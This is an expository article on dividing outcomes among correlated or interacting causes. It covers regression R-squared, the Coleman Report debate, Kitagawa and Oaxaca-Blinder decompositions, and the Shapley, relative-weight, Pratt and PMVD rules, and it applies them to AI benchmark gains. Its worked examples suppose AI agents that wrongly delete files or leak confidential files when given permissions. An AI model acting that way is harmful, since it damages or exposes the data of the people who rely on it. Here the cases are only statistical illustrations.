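# Attributing AI benchmark gains and safety failures to overlapping causes

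## Why overlapping causes have no fixed shares

Attribution means dividing an outcome among the factors that produced it. In artificial intelligence, the outcome is often a gain on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare their models. The possible factors include training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), better algorithms and better data. The outcome can also be a safety failure. When an AI agent deletes files it should have left alone, investigators ask how much of the failure was due to its training and how much was due to the permissions its operator gave it.

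People usually want to know what share of a gain or failure each factor accounts for, with the shares adding up to the whole. Such shares exist when each factor makes a separate contribution. But many factors rise and fall together or work only in combination, and then a factor's share depends on the order in which the analyst counts them. The problem is much older than AI, and the best-known dispute over it concerned American schools in the 1960s.

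### Correlation, regression and R-squared

Suppose an analyst has a benchmark score, training compute and release date for each of several language models. The usual measure of how much the scores differ is the variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean.

A regression is a formula that predicts the score from the other columns. A simple one adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute and another fixed number for each later year of release. These numbers are the coefficients, and the analyst chooses them to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The factors in the formula, here compute and release date, are called predictors. R-squared is the share of the variance in the scores that the formula accounts for. It is 0 when the formula does no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 when it predicts every score exactly.

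Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of that predictor's correlation with the outcome.

None of this is causal by itself. Release date is a proxy for whatever improved over time, such as algorithms, data and engineering practice.

### One set of scores, two divisions

Take some invented numbers. The benchmark score correlates 0.8 with the logarithm of training compute and 0.7 with release date. Compute and date also correlate 0.8 with each other, because developers have trained later models with more compute. For two predictors, R-squared follows from these three correlations:

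R² = (0.8² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.234 / 0.36 = 0.65

Compute and date together account for 65% of the variance in scores. The obvious way to divide that 65% between them is sequential attribution. An analyst fits the regression with one predictor, notes R-squared, then adds the other predictor and credits it with the increase.

| Order of counting | Credit to compute | Credit to date | Total |
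|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then date | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Date, then compute | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Both rows are correct arithmetic on the same data, but the shares are order-dependent. Compute receives nearly all of the explained variance under one order and a quarter of it under the other.

In the table, compute adds 0.16 to the explained variance when entered after date, and date adds 0.01 when entered after compute. These unique contributions sum to 0.17, leaving 0.48 of the 0.65 as shared variance. Either predictor could account for the shared variance alone, so it counts toward whichever one the analyst enters first.

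The unique contributions are small because compute and date usually rise together. Date alone predicts 64% of the variance in log compute, so only 36% is independent of date. With all variables measured in standard deviations, the regression with both predictors has a coefficient of about 0.667 for compute and 0.167 for date. A predictor's unique contribution is its squared coefficient times the share of its variance that is independent of the other predictor, which gives 0.444 × 0.36 = 0.16 for compute and 0.028 × 0.36 = 0.01 for date. Only comparisons between models of similar date and different compute, or of similar compute and different date, can separate the two effects. The rest of the list consists of newer models that had more compute and scored higher, which either predictor could explain.

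Ulrike Grömping sets out the algebra for two predictors in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). The explained variance has a term for each predictor and a mixed term that exists only because the predictors correlate. Here the terms are 0.444 for compute, 0.028 for date and 0.178 for the mixed term. The predictor that enters first is credited with its own term, the whole mixed term and part of the other predictor's term. For compute, that makes 0.444 + 0.178 + 0.018 = 0.64.

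If compute and date were uncorrelated, the mixed term and the slice would both be zero. With the same coefficients and unexplained variance, compute would then account for about 0.54 of the variance and date for about 0.03, regardless of which was added first. (The simple correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 could not both stay the same, since their squares add up to more than 1.) Adding a thousand models with the same correlations would make the estimate of 0.48 more precise, but would not settle how to divide it between compute and date. To reduce the overlap, the analyst needs models that weaken the correlation between compute and date, such as recent ones with little compute.

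Researchers can easily report an order-dependent division without meaning to. In *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping notes that the built-in "anova" function of R, a widely used statistics program, gives sequential shares, which depend on the order in which the user types the predictors. She considers these shares unacceptable except in the rare cases where the predictors have a natural order. Unique contributions do not depend on order, but they do not add up to R-squared. In the example, they would leave out almost three quarters of the explained variance. Other rules, including the Shapley value, which averages over all orders, produce a full set of shares but rely on a convention for dividing the overlap.

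### The Coleman Report

The dispute over schools began with *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (1966), by Coleman, Campbell and colleagues, usually known as the Coleman Report. Coleman and his colleagues concluded that spending per pupil and school facilities had very little relation to pupils' achievement, and that a pupil's classmates mattered more than anything else about the school. Gamoran and Long (2006), in a retrospective also titled *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, judge that the report's most cited contribution is probably the debate it provoked over school resources and family background.

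Coleman's team measured a factor's strength by the percentage of variance it explained, and they entered family background into the regression before school resources. Schools therefore received credit only for what their resources explained beyond family background. There is a case for that order, since a child has a family before it has a school. But good homes and good schools tend to go together, and under this order all of the variance they share is credited to family background.

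The economists Samuel Bowles and Henry Levin objected within two years. In *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement* (1968), they argued that the survey measured school resources poorly and controlled inadequately for social background, and that its statistical techniques did not suit predictors that depend on one another. They concluded that the data did not support many of the report's findings.

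Figures from the survey itself show how much the order can matter. *Towards an Educational Production Function* (Bowles, 1970) uses the survey's correlation tables for a sample of 1,000 black twelfth-grade students. The students' verbal scores correlate 0.261 with their parents' education and 0.308 with their teachers' verbal ability, and the two predictors correlate 0.198 with each other. The formula above gives an R-squared of about 0.14. If parents' education goes in first, each predictor receives 0.068. If teachers' ability goes in first, it receives 0.095 and parents' education receives 0.042, so teachers seem more than twice as important. The shared part is only about 0.026, far smaller than in the invented example, but it is enough to change the conclusion. This calculation uses only two predictors, and a fuller set of measures of the home would raise the amount credited to the family.

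Coleman's team could say that, among the schools of the time, measured resources added little to the prediction of test scores for anyone who already knew the pupils' backgrounds. They could not conclude that resources had little effect, because they had entered family background first, which assigned the overlap to the family. Bowles and Levin could say that the report had not established that schools had little effect. They could not conclude that schools had a large effect, because entering resources first would have assigned the overlap to schools with no better justification than Coleman's team had for assigning it to the family.

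Poor measurement made the problem worse by biasing the comparison between schools and pupils' backgrounds. Bowles pointed out that the survey recorded resources for a school as a whole, although pupils in different tracks of the same school could receive very different teaching. He expected this to lower the apparent effect of schools. He also expected it to raise the apparent effect of class and race, because poorer and minority pupils tended to get less than others in the same school.

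Alexander Mood, one of the report's co-authors, developed commonality analysis, which reports the result without requiring a choice of order. It lists the unique contribution of each predictor and puts the shared part on its own line. With two predictors, the shared part is the sum of what each explains alone, minus what they explain together. For compute and date this is 0.64 + 0.49 − 0.65 = 0.48, which leaves 0.16 unique to compute and 0.01 unique to date. Most of the explained variance therefore cannot be credited to either predictor alone. The method becomes unwieldy as predictors are added, because every combination gets its own line. Three predictors produce 7 parts and ten produce 1,023. The method also does not show whether the overlap arises because one predictor causes the other, because something else causes both, or for no causal reason.

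### Shares of variance and effects

In *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report* (1968), the economists Glen Cain and Harold Watts made a more basic criticism that applied to both the report's critics and its defenders. Neither side, they argued, had supplied a theory that would make the order of the variables worth arguing about. They were criticizing the report's method, not its substantive findings. They argued that a share of variance is the wrong quantity for anyone who wants to change an outcome. For example, height explains more of the variation in people's weight than sugar consumption does, but knowing this doesn't help someone lose weight.

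Cain and Watts give a numerical example in which the true effects are set in advance. Each unit of school quality raises a pupil's outcome by 1, and each unit of favourable background raises it by 2. School quality, background and the unmeasured factors together each have a variance of 1. Only the assignment of schools to communities changes, as if the schools were on wheels and a government could move them from one community to another. A positive correlation between school quality and background means that the good schools are in the favoured communities.

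| Correlation of school quality with background | Effect of one unit of school quality | Schools' share if counted first | Schools' share if counted last | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Schools provide exactly the same benefit in every row, but their share ranges from zero to one half, depending on which communities the good schools serve and the order in which the analyst adds the causes to the regression. The bottom row also shows why the phrase "shared variance" can mislead. When good schools serve disadvantaged communities, the benefit of the school and the handicap of the background cancel, so school quality predicts nothing on its own. It becomes a useful predictor only when the regression includes background. The formula for the shared part then gives 0 + 0.56 − 0.75, or about −0.19,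 which can't be pictured as the overlap between two circles because it is negative.

Cain and Watts recommended that policy-makers use coefficients that show the effect per dollar spent. Suppose that one unit of school quality costs $5 billion and one unit of background costs $25 billion. A billion dollars spent on schools then raises the outcome by 0.2 units, while the same amount spent on background raises it by 0.08, even though background has the larger effect per unit and the larger share of variance. They also warned that an analyst who judges policies by explained variance may call a policy weak merely because nobody has yet applied it forcefully.

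Overlap also affects coefficients, because when two predictors seldom vary independently, a small sample gives poor estimates of their separate effects. But better data can reduce that uncertainty, and each coefficient is a definite quantity that does not depend on the order in which the predictors are counted. The coefficient does depend on the analyst having the right model. Bowles's own regression, with four measures of the home and two of the school, accounted for only 17% of the variance in verbal scores. From a version with two more school-related measures, he estimated that students whose schools had inputs one standard deviation above the average scored slightly over two thirds of a standard deviation higher in achievement than students whose schools had inputs one standard deviation below it. He put this gap at roughly two years of scholastic progress, but urged extreme caution with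 these results. If they are roughly right, a factor with a modest share of the variance can still make a difference that a school board would care about.

### Factors that vary together and factors that interact

The factors discussed so far vary together in the data. Bowles, borrowing an analogy from the economists Marschak and Andrews, compared education researchers with an agronomist, who can vary seed, water and fertiliser in any combination and observe the effect on the crop. Researchers using survey data have to work with the combinations that school boards and families have produced. If they could assign teachers to pupils at random, this would remove the correlation between home and school, and therefore the order-dependence in the tables above.

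Order-dependence also arises from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Random assignment does not remove them. Bowles remarked that one common form of regression would imply that better teachers help the children of well-educated parents more than the children of illiterate parents. He assumed in his own regressions that effects add up, as Cain and Watts did in their example.

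When the effects of two causes don't simply add up, each cause's share of the total can depend on which one is counted first. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model in an old and a new harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. The developer runs all four combinations enough times to remove any noise. The old model scores 20 in the old harness and 30 in the new one, while the new model scores 40 and 60, for a total gain of 40 points. If the developer replaces the model first, the model adds 20 points and the harness adds 20. If the developer replaces the harness first, the harness adds 10 and the model adds 30. Correlation and measurement error can't explain the difference, because the test has neither. Ten of the 40 points appear only when both parts are new, and the experiment measures those ten points exactly but gives no reason to assign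 them to either the model or the harness.

Whether the causes interact also depends on the scale. In this example, the new model doubles the score and the new harness multiplies it by 1.5, whichever comes first, so an analyst who uses ratios instead of differences finds no interaction.

Some interactions remain whatever scale is used. Suppose that an agent leaks confidential files only if its training has left it inclined to share them and its operator has given it network access, and that tests of all four combinations confirm this. An investigator who starts with neither factor and adds them one at a time will attribute the whole leak to whichever was added second. Further tests will only confirm that result, whereas a wider range of models would have reduced the advantage that compute or date gained from being counted first.

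## Deciding what is to be divided

Someone who asks how much of an outcome was due to a factor may be asking about the variation across many systems, the gap between two particular systems, the risk of a kind of failure, or the occurrence of one event. A factor can have a large share of one of these quantities and no share of another, so an analyst has to choose the quantity before choosing a rule for dividing it.

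### Four quantities in one example

Suppose a company runs many AI agents, all with permission to delete files. Without the permission, an agent can't delete anything. With it alone, an agent wrongly deletes a file in 1% of its tasks. Training that rewards speed adds 6 percentage points to this rate, and long working sessions add 2. Half the agents were trained with the speed reward and half work in long sessions, with no correlation between the two. The agents therefore fall into four equal groups, with deletion rates of 1%, 3%, 7% and 9%.

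In the formulas below, b is a factor's effect on the deletion rate, X is 1 if an agent has the factor and 0 otherwise, Y is an agent's deletion rate, and P is the probability of a wrongful deletion.

| Quantity | A factor's share | Speed reward | Long sessions | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in deletion rates across all agents | b² × Var(X) / Var(Y) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Gap between a 9% agent and a 1% agent | b × (X₁ − X₂) / (Y₁ − Y₂) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
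| Risk of deletion across all agents | (P − P without the factor) / P | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| One deletion by a 9% agent | Probability that it would not have happened without the factor | 67% | 22% | 100% |

The speed reward has three times the effect of long sessions but accounts for nine times as much of the variance, because variance depends on the squares of the effects. The gap between two agents that differ in both factors is the sum of the effects, so the reward accounts for 6 of the 8 points. But session length accounts for the whole gap between an agent at 9% and an agent at 7%, because they differ only in session length.

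The average risk is 5%. Without the speed reward it would be 2%, and epidemiologists call this 60% reduction the attributable fraction. The three fractions add up to 180% because a single deletion may depend on both the permission and the reward, and so count towards both fractions.

To calculate the probability that a particular deletion would not have happened without the speed reward, we must also assume that the reward never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. The probability is then (P with the reward − P without it) / P with the reward, or (9 − 3) / 9 = 67%. This is not the share of the deletion that the reward caused, since the agent either would have deleted the file anyway or would not have.

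Every agent has permission, so permission explains none of the variance, but no deletion could happen without it. The same is true of any ingredient that all the systems in a sample share. If every language model on a list learned from web text, the list can't show what web text contributes, however many models it includes. Cain and Watts warn about a milder case, policies that nobody has yet applied forcefully, where a factor has varied too little to show its effect.

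### The choice of scale

Suppose one improvement to a training method triples its efficiency and another quadruples it. Together they raise efficiency from 1 unit to 12, a gain of 11. The tripling accounts for 2 of those 11 units if the analyst counts it first (from 1 to 3), but 8 if the analyst counts it last (from 4 to 12). On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for log 3 / log 12, or 44% of the gain, in either order, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

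Another analyst might measure the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which falls from 12 units to 1. The tripling now saves 8 units when it comes first (12 to 4) and only 2 when it comes last (3 to 1). The improvements are the same as before, but an improvement now gets more credit when it comes first instead of last. Because the improvements multiply, logarithms are the natural choice for describing them, but someone who pays for the compute may still care about the units saved.

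Epidemiologists face the same choice. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (2017) give the risk of lung cancer for people with and without exposure to tobacco smoke and asbestos. Per 10,000 people, there are 11 cases with neither exposure, 67 with asbestos alone, 95 with smoking alone and 450 with both. Asbestos alone adds 56 cases and smoking alone adds 84, but together they add 439, far more than the sum of 140. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk by about 6.1 and smoking alone by about 8.6, so if the effects multiplied, there would be about 579 cases with both exposures, more than the actual 450. The combined effect is therefore larger than expected on the additive scale and smaller than expected on the multiplicative one. As the slides note, if both exposures affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales.

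The additive scale has a practical advantage for decisions about risk because differences in probability translate directly into numbers of individuals at risk (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007). *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) cites the STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting observational studies, which describes a consensus that absolute risks are better suited to public health and clinical decisions. But readers often cannot judge the interaction on both scales because papers leave out the information needed, as Knol and VanderWeele (2012) found in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*. Printing the outcome for all four combinations, as the slides do, lets readers work out the interaction on either scale.

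Changing the scale does not always remove the interaction. Suppose an old model in an old harness solves 20% of a benchmark's problems. Replacing only the model raises the score to 40%, replacing only the harness raises it to 30%, and replacing both raises it to 70%. Log-odds are a common alternative to percentage points. The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 20% has odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point can represent a large proportional change in the number of successes or failures.

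| Order of counting | Model, points | Harness, points | Model, log-odds | Harness, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then harness | 20 | 30 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Harness, then model | 40 | 10 | 1.69 | 0.54 |
| Average of both orders | 30 | 20 | 1.34 | 0.90 |

In percentage points, the model accounts for 40% of the gain when it comes first and 80% when it comes last. In log-odds, it accounts for 44% and 76%. The order matters slightly less in log-odds, but it still changes which factor seems more important. Ratios do not remove the order-dependence either, since doubling the score and then multiplying it by 1.5 would give 60%, not 70%. The effects would add up only on a scale where the step from 40% to 70% equals the step from 20% to 30%, and such a scale would be hard to justify on other grounds.

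Averaging over orders gives the model about 60% of the gain on both scales, but that agreement is a coincidence, and the analyst still has to choose a scale. If the scores were 50% with neither change, 90% with only the new model, 60% with only the new harness and 99% with both, the model's average share would be 81% in percentage points and 69% in log-odds.

### The gap between two groups

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa set out a method that social scientists use to divide a gap between two groups into parts in *Components of a Difference between Two Rates* (1955). Two cities may have different death rates because one has older residents, or because people of the same age die at different rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes her method as separating the effect of a group's composition from the effect of its rates within each category.

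Suppose an AI agent's overall failure rate rises from 8% to 9.8% after an upgrade, and users also start giving it harder work.

| Task type | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Complex | 20% | 60% | 20% | 15% |

The agent fails less often on both types of task. The overall failure rate rises only because complex tasks make up more of the work. To measure the effect of the new mix, the analyst multiplies the change in each type's share by that type's failure rate and adds the results. With the old failure rates, the new mix adds 6.0 points, which leaves −4.2 points for the agent's improvement. With the new failure rates, the mix adds 5.2 points and the improvement contributes −3.4. Kitagawa's two-component method uses the average of the old and new rates, which gives 5.6 and −3.8.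 Her three-component method reports the interaction separately. With the old mix and failure rates as the baseline, the mix adds 6.0 points, the improvement contributes −3.4 and the interaction contributes −0.8.

Using the old failure rates amounts to changing the mix first and the agent second. The overall failure rate would rise from 8% to 14%, then fall to 9.8%. Using the new rates reverses the order, so the choice of reference is another form of order-dependence.

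The example also shows why a gap should not be treated like a variance. The change in mix accounts for more than three times the gap, because the improvement in the agent offsets most of that change's effect. Kitagawa, as quoted in a 2023 version of Oaxaca and Sierminska's paper, warned that a difference between two rates is "not the equivalent of a concept like total variance". Adding predictors to a regression explains more of the variance, but adding a factor to a decomposition of a gap can make the unexplained part larger.

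Economists know a regression version of the method as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder's *Wage Discrimination* (1973). The analyst fits a separate regression for each group. With one predictor X, such as years of experience, a coefficient b for each group, and wages in logarithms, the gap is:

mean wage of men − mean wage of women = b(men) × [mean X of men − mean X of women] + [b(men) − b(women)] × mean X of women + difference in constants

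The first term, the explained part, is the gap that would remain if the labour market rewarded women's experience as it rewards men's. The rest is the unexplained part, which some researchers interpret as discrimination. Each additional predictor adds its own pair of terms. If an analyst instead takes women's coefficients as the reference, the explained part uses b(women), and the difference in coefficients applies to men's mean experience. This generally changes how the gap is divided but not its total. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that, when outcomes are yes or no and the predictors are categories, Kitagawa's method is a special case of this one.

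In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) apply the method to American men and women in 2000, whose average log wages differed by 0.233, or roughly 23%. With men's coefficients as the reference, differences in measured characteristics explain 0.197 of the gap, including 0.137 from lifetime work experience, and 0.036 remains unexplained. They also present a version that uses women's coefficients, which answers a different question. They conclude that no choice of reference group is the right one, and that the analyst should pick a meaningful counterfactual.

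Several economists have proposed compromises between the two references, such as weighting men's and women's coefficients equally or by each group's share of the workforce. Oaxaca (2009) points out in his teaching notes, *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, that there are infinitely many possible choices. He prefers coefficients from a regression on both groups together, which he considers reasonable but not the only correct choice.

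The order of the predictors doesn't matter once the analyst has fixed the reference and included all of them in one regression. Fortin and colleagues point out that it does matter in a series of decompositions that each include only some of the predictors. Categorical predictors create another difficulty, because a regression measures each category against one that the analyst leaves out. In Oaxaca's example of American professors, men's and women's salaries differ by 26.6 log points (hundredths of a unit of log salary), of which 9.0 are unexplained. Degree type contributes −19.3 points to the unexplained part if the omitted category is professors without an advanced degree, but −1.1 if it is professors with a PhD. The constant's contribution changes by an offsetting amount, so the unexplained total stays at 9.0.

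None of these calculations shows why the groups differ. Fortin and colleagues warn that group membership may itself affect the characteristics that seem to explain the gap. Similarly, if users gave the upgraded agent harder tasks because it had improved, the change in task mix would be partly an effect of the upgrade, but the decomposition would count it separately.

### Choices to make before calculating

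A claim such as "the new harness accounts for 40% of the gain" has a definite meaning only after the analyst has specified the outcome, scale, baseline, population and list of factors.

Defining the outcome means choosing a unit of measurement as well as choosing whether to divide a variance, a gap, a risk or an event. Long sessions might raise an agent's deletions per task without raising its deletions per hour. The scale should also suit the decision. A company that wants to know how many deletions a change would prevent needs differences in probability, even if ratios describe the factors' effects more simply.

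The baseline is the combination of factors from which the comparison starts. In the benchmark example, the new harness adds 10 points to the old model and 30 to the new one. A developer who has committed to the new model and is deciding whether to replace its harness needs only the 30-point figure. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress make a similar choice when they pick a reference model.

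A cause's share depends on the population, even when every effect stays the same. If a tenth of the company's agents had the speed reward, instead of half, the reward's share of the variance would fall from 90% to 76%, and the share of risk that would vanish without it would fall from 60% to 23%. A share calculated from one company's agents may therefore be wrong for another's.

The result also depends on which factors the analyst lists and how finely the analyst divides them. In the earlier example, a leak required both the agent's training and its network access, and averaging over both orders credits half the leak to each. If network access requires two separate settings and the analyst lists them as two factors, averaging over all orders gives each of the three factors a third. Training's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the agent has changed.

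## Rules for dividing the shared part

An analyst who divides the variance in a set of benchmark scores among several factors needs a rule for assigning the variance they share. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have proposed many. The main ones require only the correlations among the factors and the outcome, and they all give the same answer when the factors are uncorrelated. In the invented example where compute and release date together account for 0.65 of the variance, the share assigned to compute ranges from 0.16 to 0.64, depending on the rule.

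Sequential attribution is the simplest rule, but the order needs a good justification. Grömping notes that researchers often let an automatic selection procedure choose the order, and that the resulting shares can be quite arbitrary. A procedure that starts with the best single predictor would choose compute here and credit it with 98% of the explained variance. If date's correlation had been just above compute's in a slightly different sample, date would have received most of the credit.

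### Averaging over all orders

Another approach is to try every order and take the average. Compute adds 0.64 when it goes first and 0.16 when it goes second, so its average is 0.40. Date adds 0.49 and 0.01, for an average of 0.25. This is the Shapley value. In general, the share of factor j is:

share of j = Σ [s! (p − s − 1)! / p!] × [R²(S and j) − R²(S)]

Here p is the number of factors, the sum runs over every set S of factors other than j, and s is the number of factors in S. The term with factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With three factors, j comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. In the orders where j is second, each of the other two factors comes first half the time.

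Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this average in a 1980 textbook, and William Kruskal made it better known in 1987. Researchers in several fields have since reinvented it, including David Budescu, whose dominance analysis (1993) gives the same shares. The average also works outside ordinary regression. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses it to unify measures of importance for a wider class of regressions, and *qshap* (2026) applies it to gradient-boosted trees, which combine the predictions of many small decision trees.

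Lloyd Shapley derived the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two factors that add the same amount to every combination of the others receive equal shares.
- A factor that adds nothing to any combination receives nothing.
- If the total is the sum of two quantities, a factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

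These conditions seem reasonable for a game, but it is less clear why they should govern explained variance. Grömping observed in 2015 that nobody had yet worked out what the conditions imply statistically. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that R-squared may not suit the additive framework behind Shapley shares, especially when factors are correlated or some are irrelevant. In the example, compute's share is 0.40, but compute alone explains 0.64, so adding up shares does not tell us how much a subset of the factors would explain.

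Another objection, from Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019) in *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares*, is that someone who wants to know a factor's importance in the full regression may see no reason to count its importance in smaller ones. Nearly all of date's 0.25 comes from a regression that leaves out compute, even though the analyst has the compute figures.

Dominance analysis also compares factors without averaging. One factor completely dominates another if it adds more to every set of the remaining factors, including the empty set. Compute and date are the only two factors here, so compute completely dominates date because it explains more on its own. This ranking holds however the analyst weighs small sets against large ones. Many factors require many more comparisons, though, and Grömping thinks the effort would be better spent on improving the regression.

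She recommends reporting each Shapley share with a "joint contribution", which is the variance the factor explains on its own minus its Shapley share. This is 0.24 for both compute and date, or half of the variance they share. *Measures of predictor sensitivity for order-insensitive partitioning of multiple correlation* (Zahran, Long and Berry, 2012) proposes statistics for how sensitive a share is to the other predictors in the regression. Even a simple range would help, because 0.40 looks much less definite next to a range of 0.16 to 0.64.

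### Relative weights

Computing the Shapley value requires a regression for every subset of the factors, and 20 factors have over a million subsets. Shabuz and Garthwaite report that software fitted all the regressions for 12 factors in 0.28 seconds but could not calculate the shares for 20. They found that using 500 random orders of the factors gave a good approximation.

Jeff Johnson's relative weights (2000) avoid the problem by replacing the factors with uncorrelated stand-ins. Each stand-in is a mixture of the original factors, and together they match the originals as closely as possible. The calculation for compute and date has three steps:

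1. Construct the stand-ins. Each has a squared correlation of 0.8 with its own factor and 0.2 with the other.
2. Square each stand-in's correlation with the benchmark score. This gives 0.45 for compute's stand-in and 0.20 for date's. They add up to 0.65 with no overlap.
3. Return the credit to the original factors in proportion to the squared correlations from the first step. Compute receives 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40, and date receives 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.25.

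An older method stops after the second step and gives 0.45 and 0.20. Its weakness is that a stand-in can differ greatly from the original when the factors are highly correlated.

With two factors, relative weights always equal Shapley shares. Thomas and colleagues proved this in 2014, but they considered the reasoning behind relative weights flawed and recommended that researchers stop using them. Grömping disagreed. She prefers the Shapley value but accepts relative weights as a substitute when there are too many factors to compute it. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) also defends relative weights as one of many valid ways to approximate the Shapley value.

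Their simulations, with three to ten predictors, revealed a practical fault. When most of the predictors rise and fall together, each has similar correlations with all the stand-ins, so the third step pulls the shares towards their average. In data on the job performance of 324 people, the Shapley value gave the strongest of seven predictors 21.3% of the explained variance and the weakest 9.9%, while relative weights gave them 19.1% and 10.6%. The same fault could affect results for a set of language models in which compute, data, model size and release date all increase together.

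*Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (Chang and Chen, 2025) uses Shapley shares and their approximations to choose which predictors to include in a regression. The resulting predictions were often at least as good as those from leading selection methods. This is evidence that the shares help with prediction, but a good predictor may have no effect on the outcome.

### Pratt's product measure

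Paul Hoffman proposed a quicker rule, which needs no averaging, in 1960, and John Pratt supplied axioms for it in 1987. A factor's share is its coefficient, measured in standard deviations, multiplied by its correlation with the outcome. Compute receives 0.667 × 0.8 = 0.533 and date receives 0.167 × 0.7 = 0.117. The shares always add up to R-squared.

However, a share can be negative. If the correlation between date and score were 0.6 instead of 0.7, date's coefficient would be −0.111 and its share −0.067. Compute's share would be 0.711, which is 110% of the explained variance of 0.644. Feldman (2007), in *A Theory of Attribution*, found a real case in the answers of 601 married people to a 1969 *Psychology Today* survey, which the economist Ray Fair had studied earlier. An equivalent rule gave age −10% of the explained variance in how often people had affairs, and years of marriage 39%.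 When Feldman removed age from the regression, the share for years of marriage fell to 25%.

Supporters of Pratt's measure treat a negative share as a warning to investigate the data before drawing conclusions. Grömping rejects the measure because she considers non-negative shares essential. She is also unconvinced by one of Pratt's axioms, which requires a group of factors to keep its total share when the analyst replaces its members with combinations of them. Her reason is that the new combinations also have different correlations with the factors outside the group.

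### Feldman's proportional rule

Barry Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition, or PMVD, also averages over orders, but it gives an order more weight when less variance remains to be explained after each step before the last factor enters. Entering compute first leaves 0.01 of explained variance for date, while entering date first leaves 0.16 for compute, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.01 to 1/0.16, or 94% to 6%. Compute receives 0.94 × 0.64 + 0.06 × 0.16 = 0.612, and date receives the remaining 0.038.

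Feldman interprets a factor's share of the total as the probability that it is the most important factor. This probability comes from his weighting formula, so the 94% does not measure how strongly the data support compute as the most important factor. Feldman describes a family of rules that includes the Shapley value and PMVD. A rule halfway between them takes the square root of each weight, which gives compute 0.544 and date 0.106. An analyst cannot determine from the data which rule in the family to use.

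| Rule | Compute | Date | Compute's part of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, compute first | 0.64 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Sequential, date first | 0.16 | 0.49 | 25% |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Relative weights | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Pratt's product measure | 0.533 | 0.117 | 82% |
| PMVD | 0.612 | 0.038 | 94% |

With two factors, the rules differ only in how they treat the mixed term, which is the explained variance that exists because the factors correlate. Compute's own term is 0.444, date's is 0.028 and the mixed term is 0.178. Pratt's measure gives each factor half of the mixed term. PMVD divides it in proportion to the factors' own terms, so compute gets nearly all of it. The Shapley value splits it in half and also moves 0.133 from compute to date. This transfer from the stronger factor to the weaker one grows with the correlation, until two perfectly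 correlated factors receive equal shares.

The rules sometimes produce the same ranking but different amounts. Grömping applied them to fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, with five predictors. She excluded the sequential rule because its results depend on the order in which predictors are added. Education ranked first under all the other rules, but the sizes of the shares varied widely.

### Credit for a factor with no coefficient

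Supporters of the Shapley value and of PMVD disagree mainly about whether a factor with a coefficient of zero can receive credit because it correlates with a factor whose coefficient is not zero. Suppose that date's correlation with the score is 0.64, which is what we would expect if date were related to the score only through compute (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Date's coefficient is then zero, and adding date to a regression that already includes compute explains no more of the variance. The Shapley value still gives date 0.205 of the 0.64 explained variance, almost a third, while PMVD and Pratt's measure give it nothing.

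Shapley's conditions allow this because they rule out credit only for a factor that adds nothing to any combination, and date adds 0.41 when it enters first. Feldman's exclusion condition rules out credit for a factor that adds nothing once all the others are in the regression. The rival condition, inclusion, requires that a factor receive some credit if it adds anything in any order. Feldman proves that, given certain other conditions, replacing exclusion with inclusion turns PMVD into the Shapley value.

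Researchers who study computer simulations have often sided with Feldman when dividing the variation in a simulation's output among its uncertain inputs. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) reports that some of them call it "Shapley's joke" when an input that the simulation doesn't use receives credit through its correlation with another. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends Feldman's approach beyond linear regression to prevent this, and *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) also calls such credit undesirable. The case for giving an unused input no credit is strong in a simulation because researchers can read the program and confirm that it ignores the input, but they have no comparable program that shows how release date affects benchmark scores.

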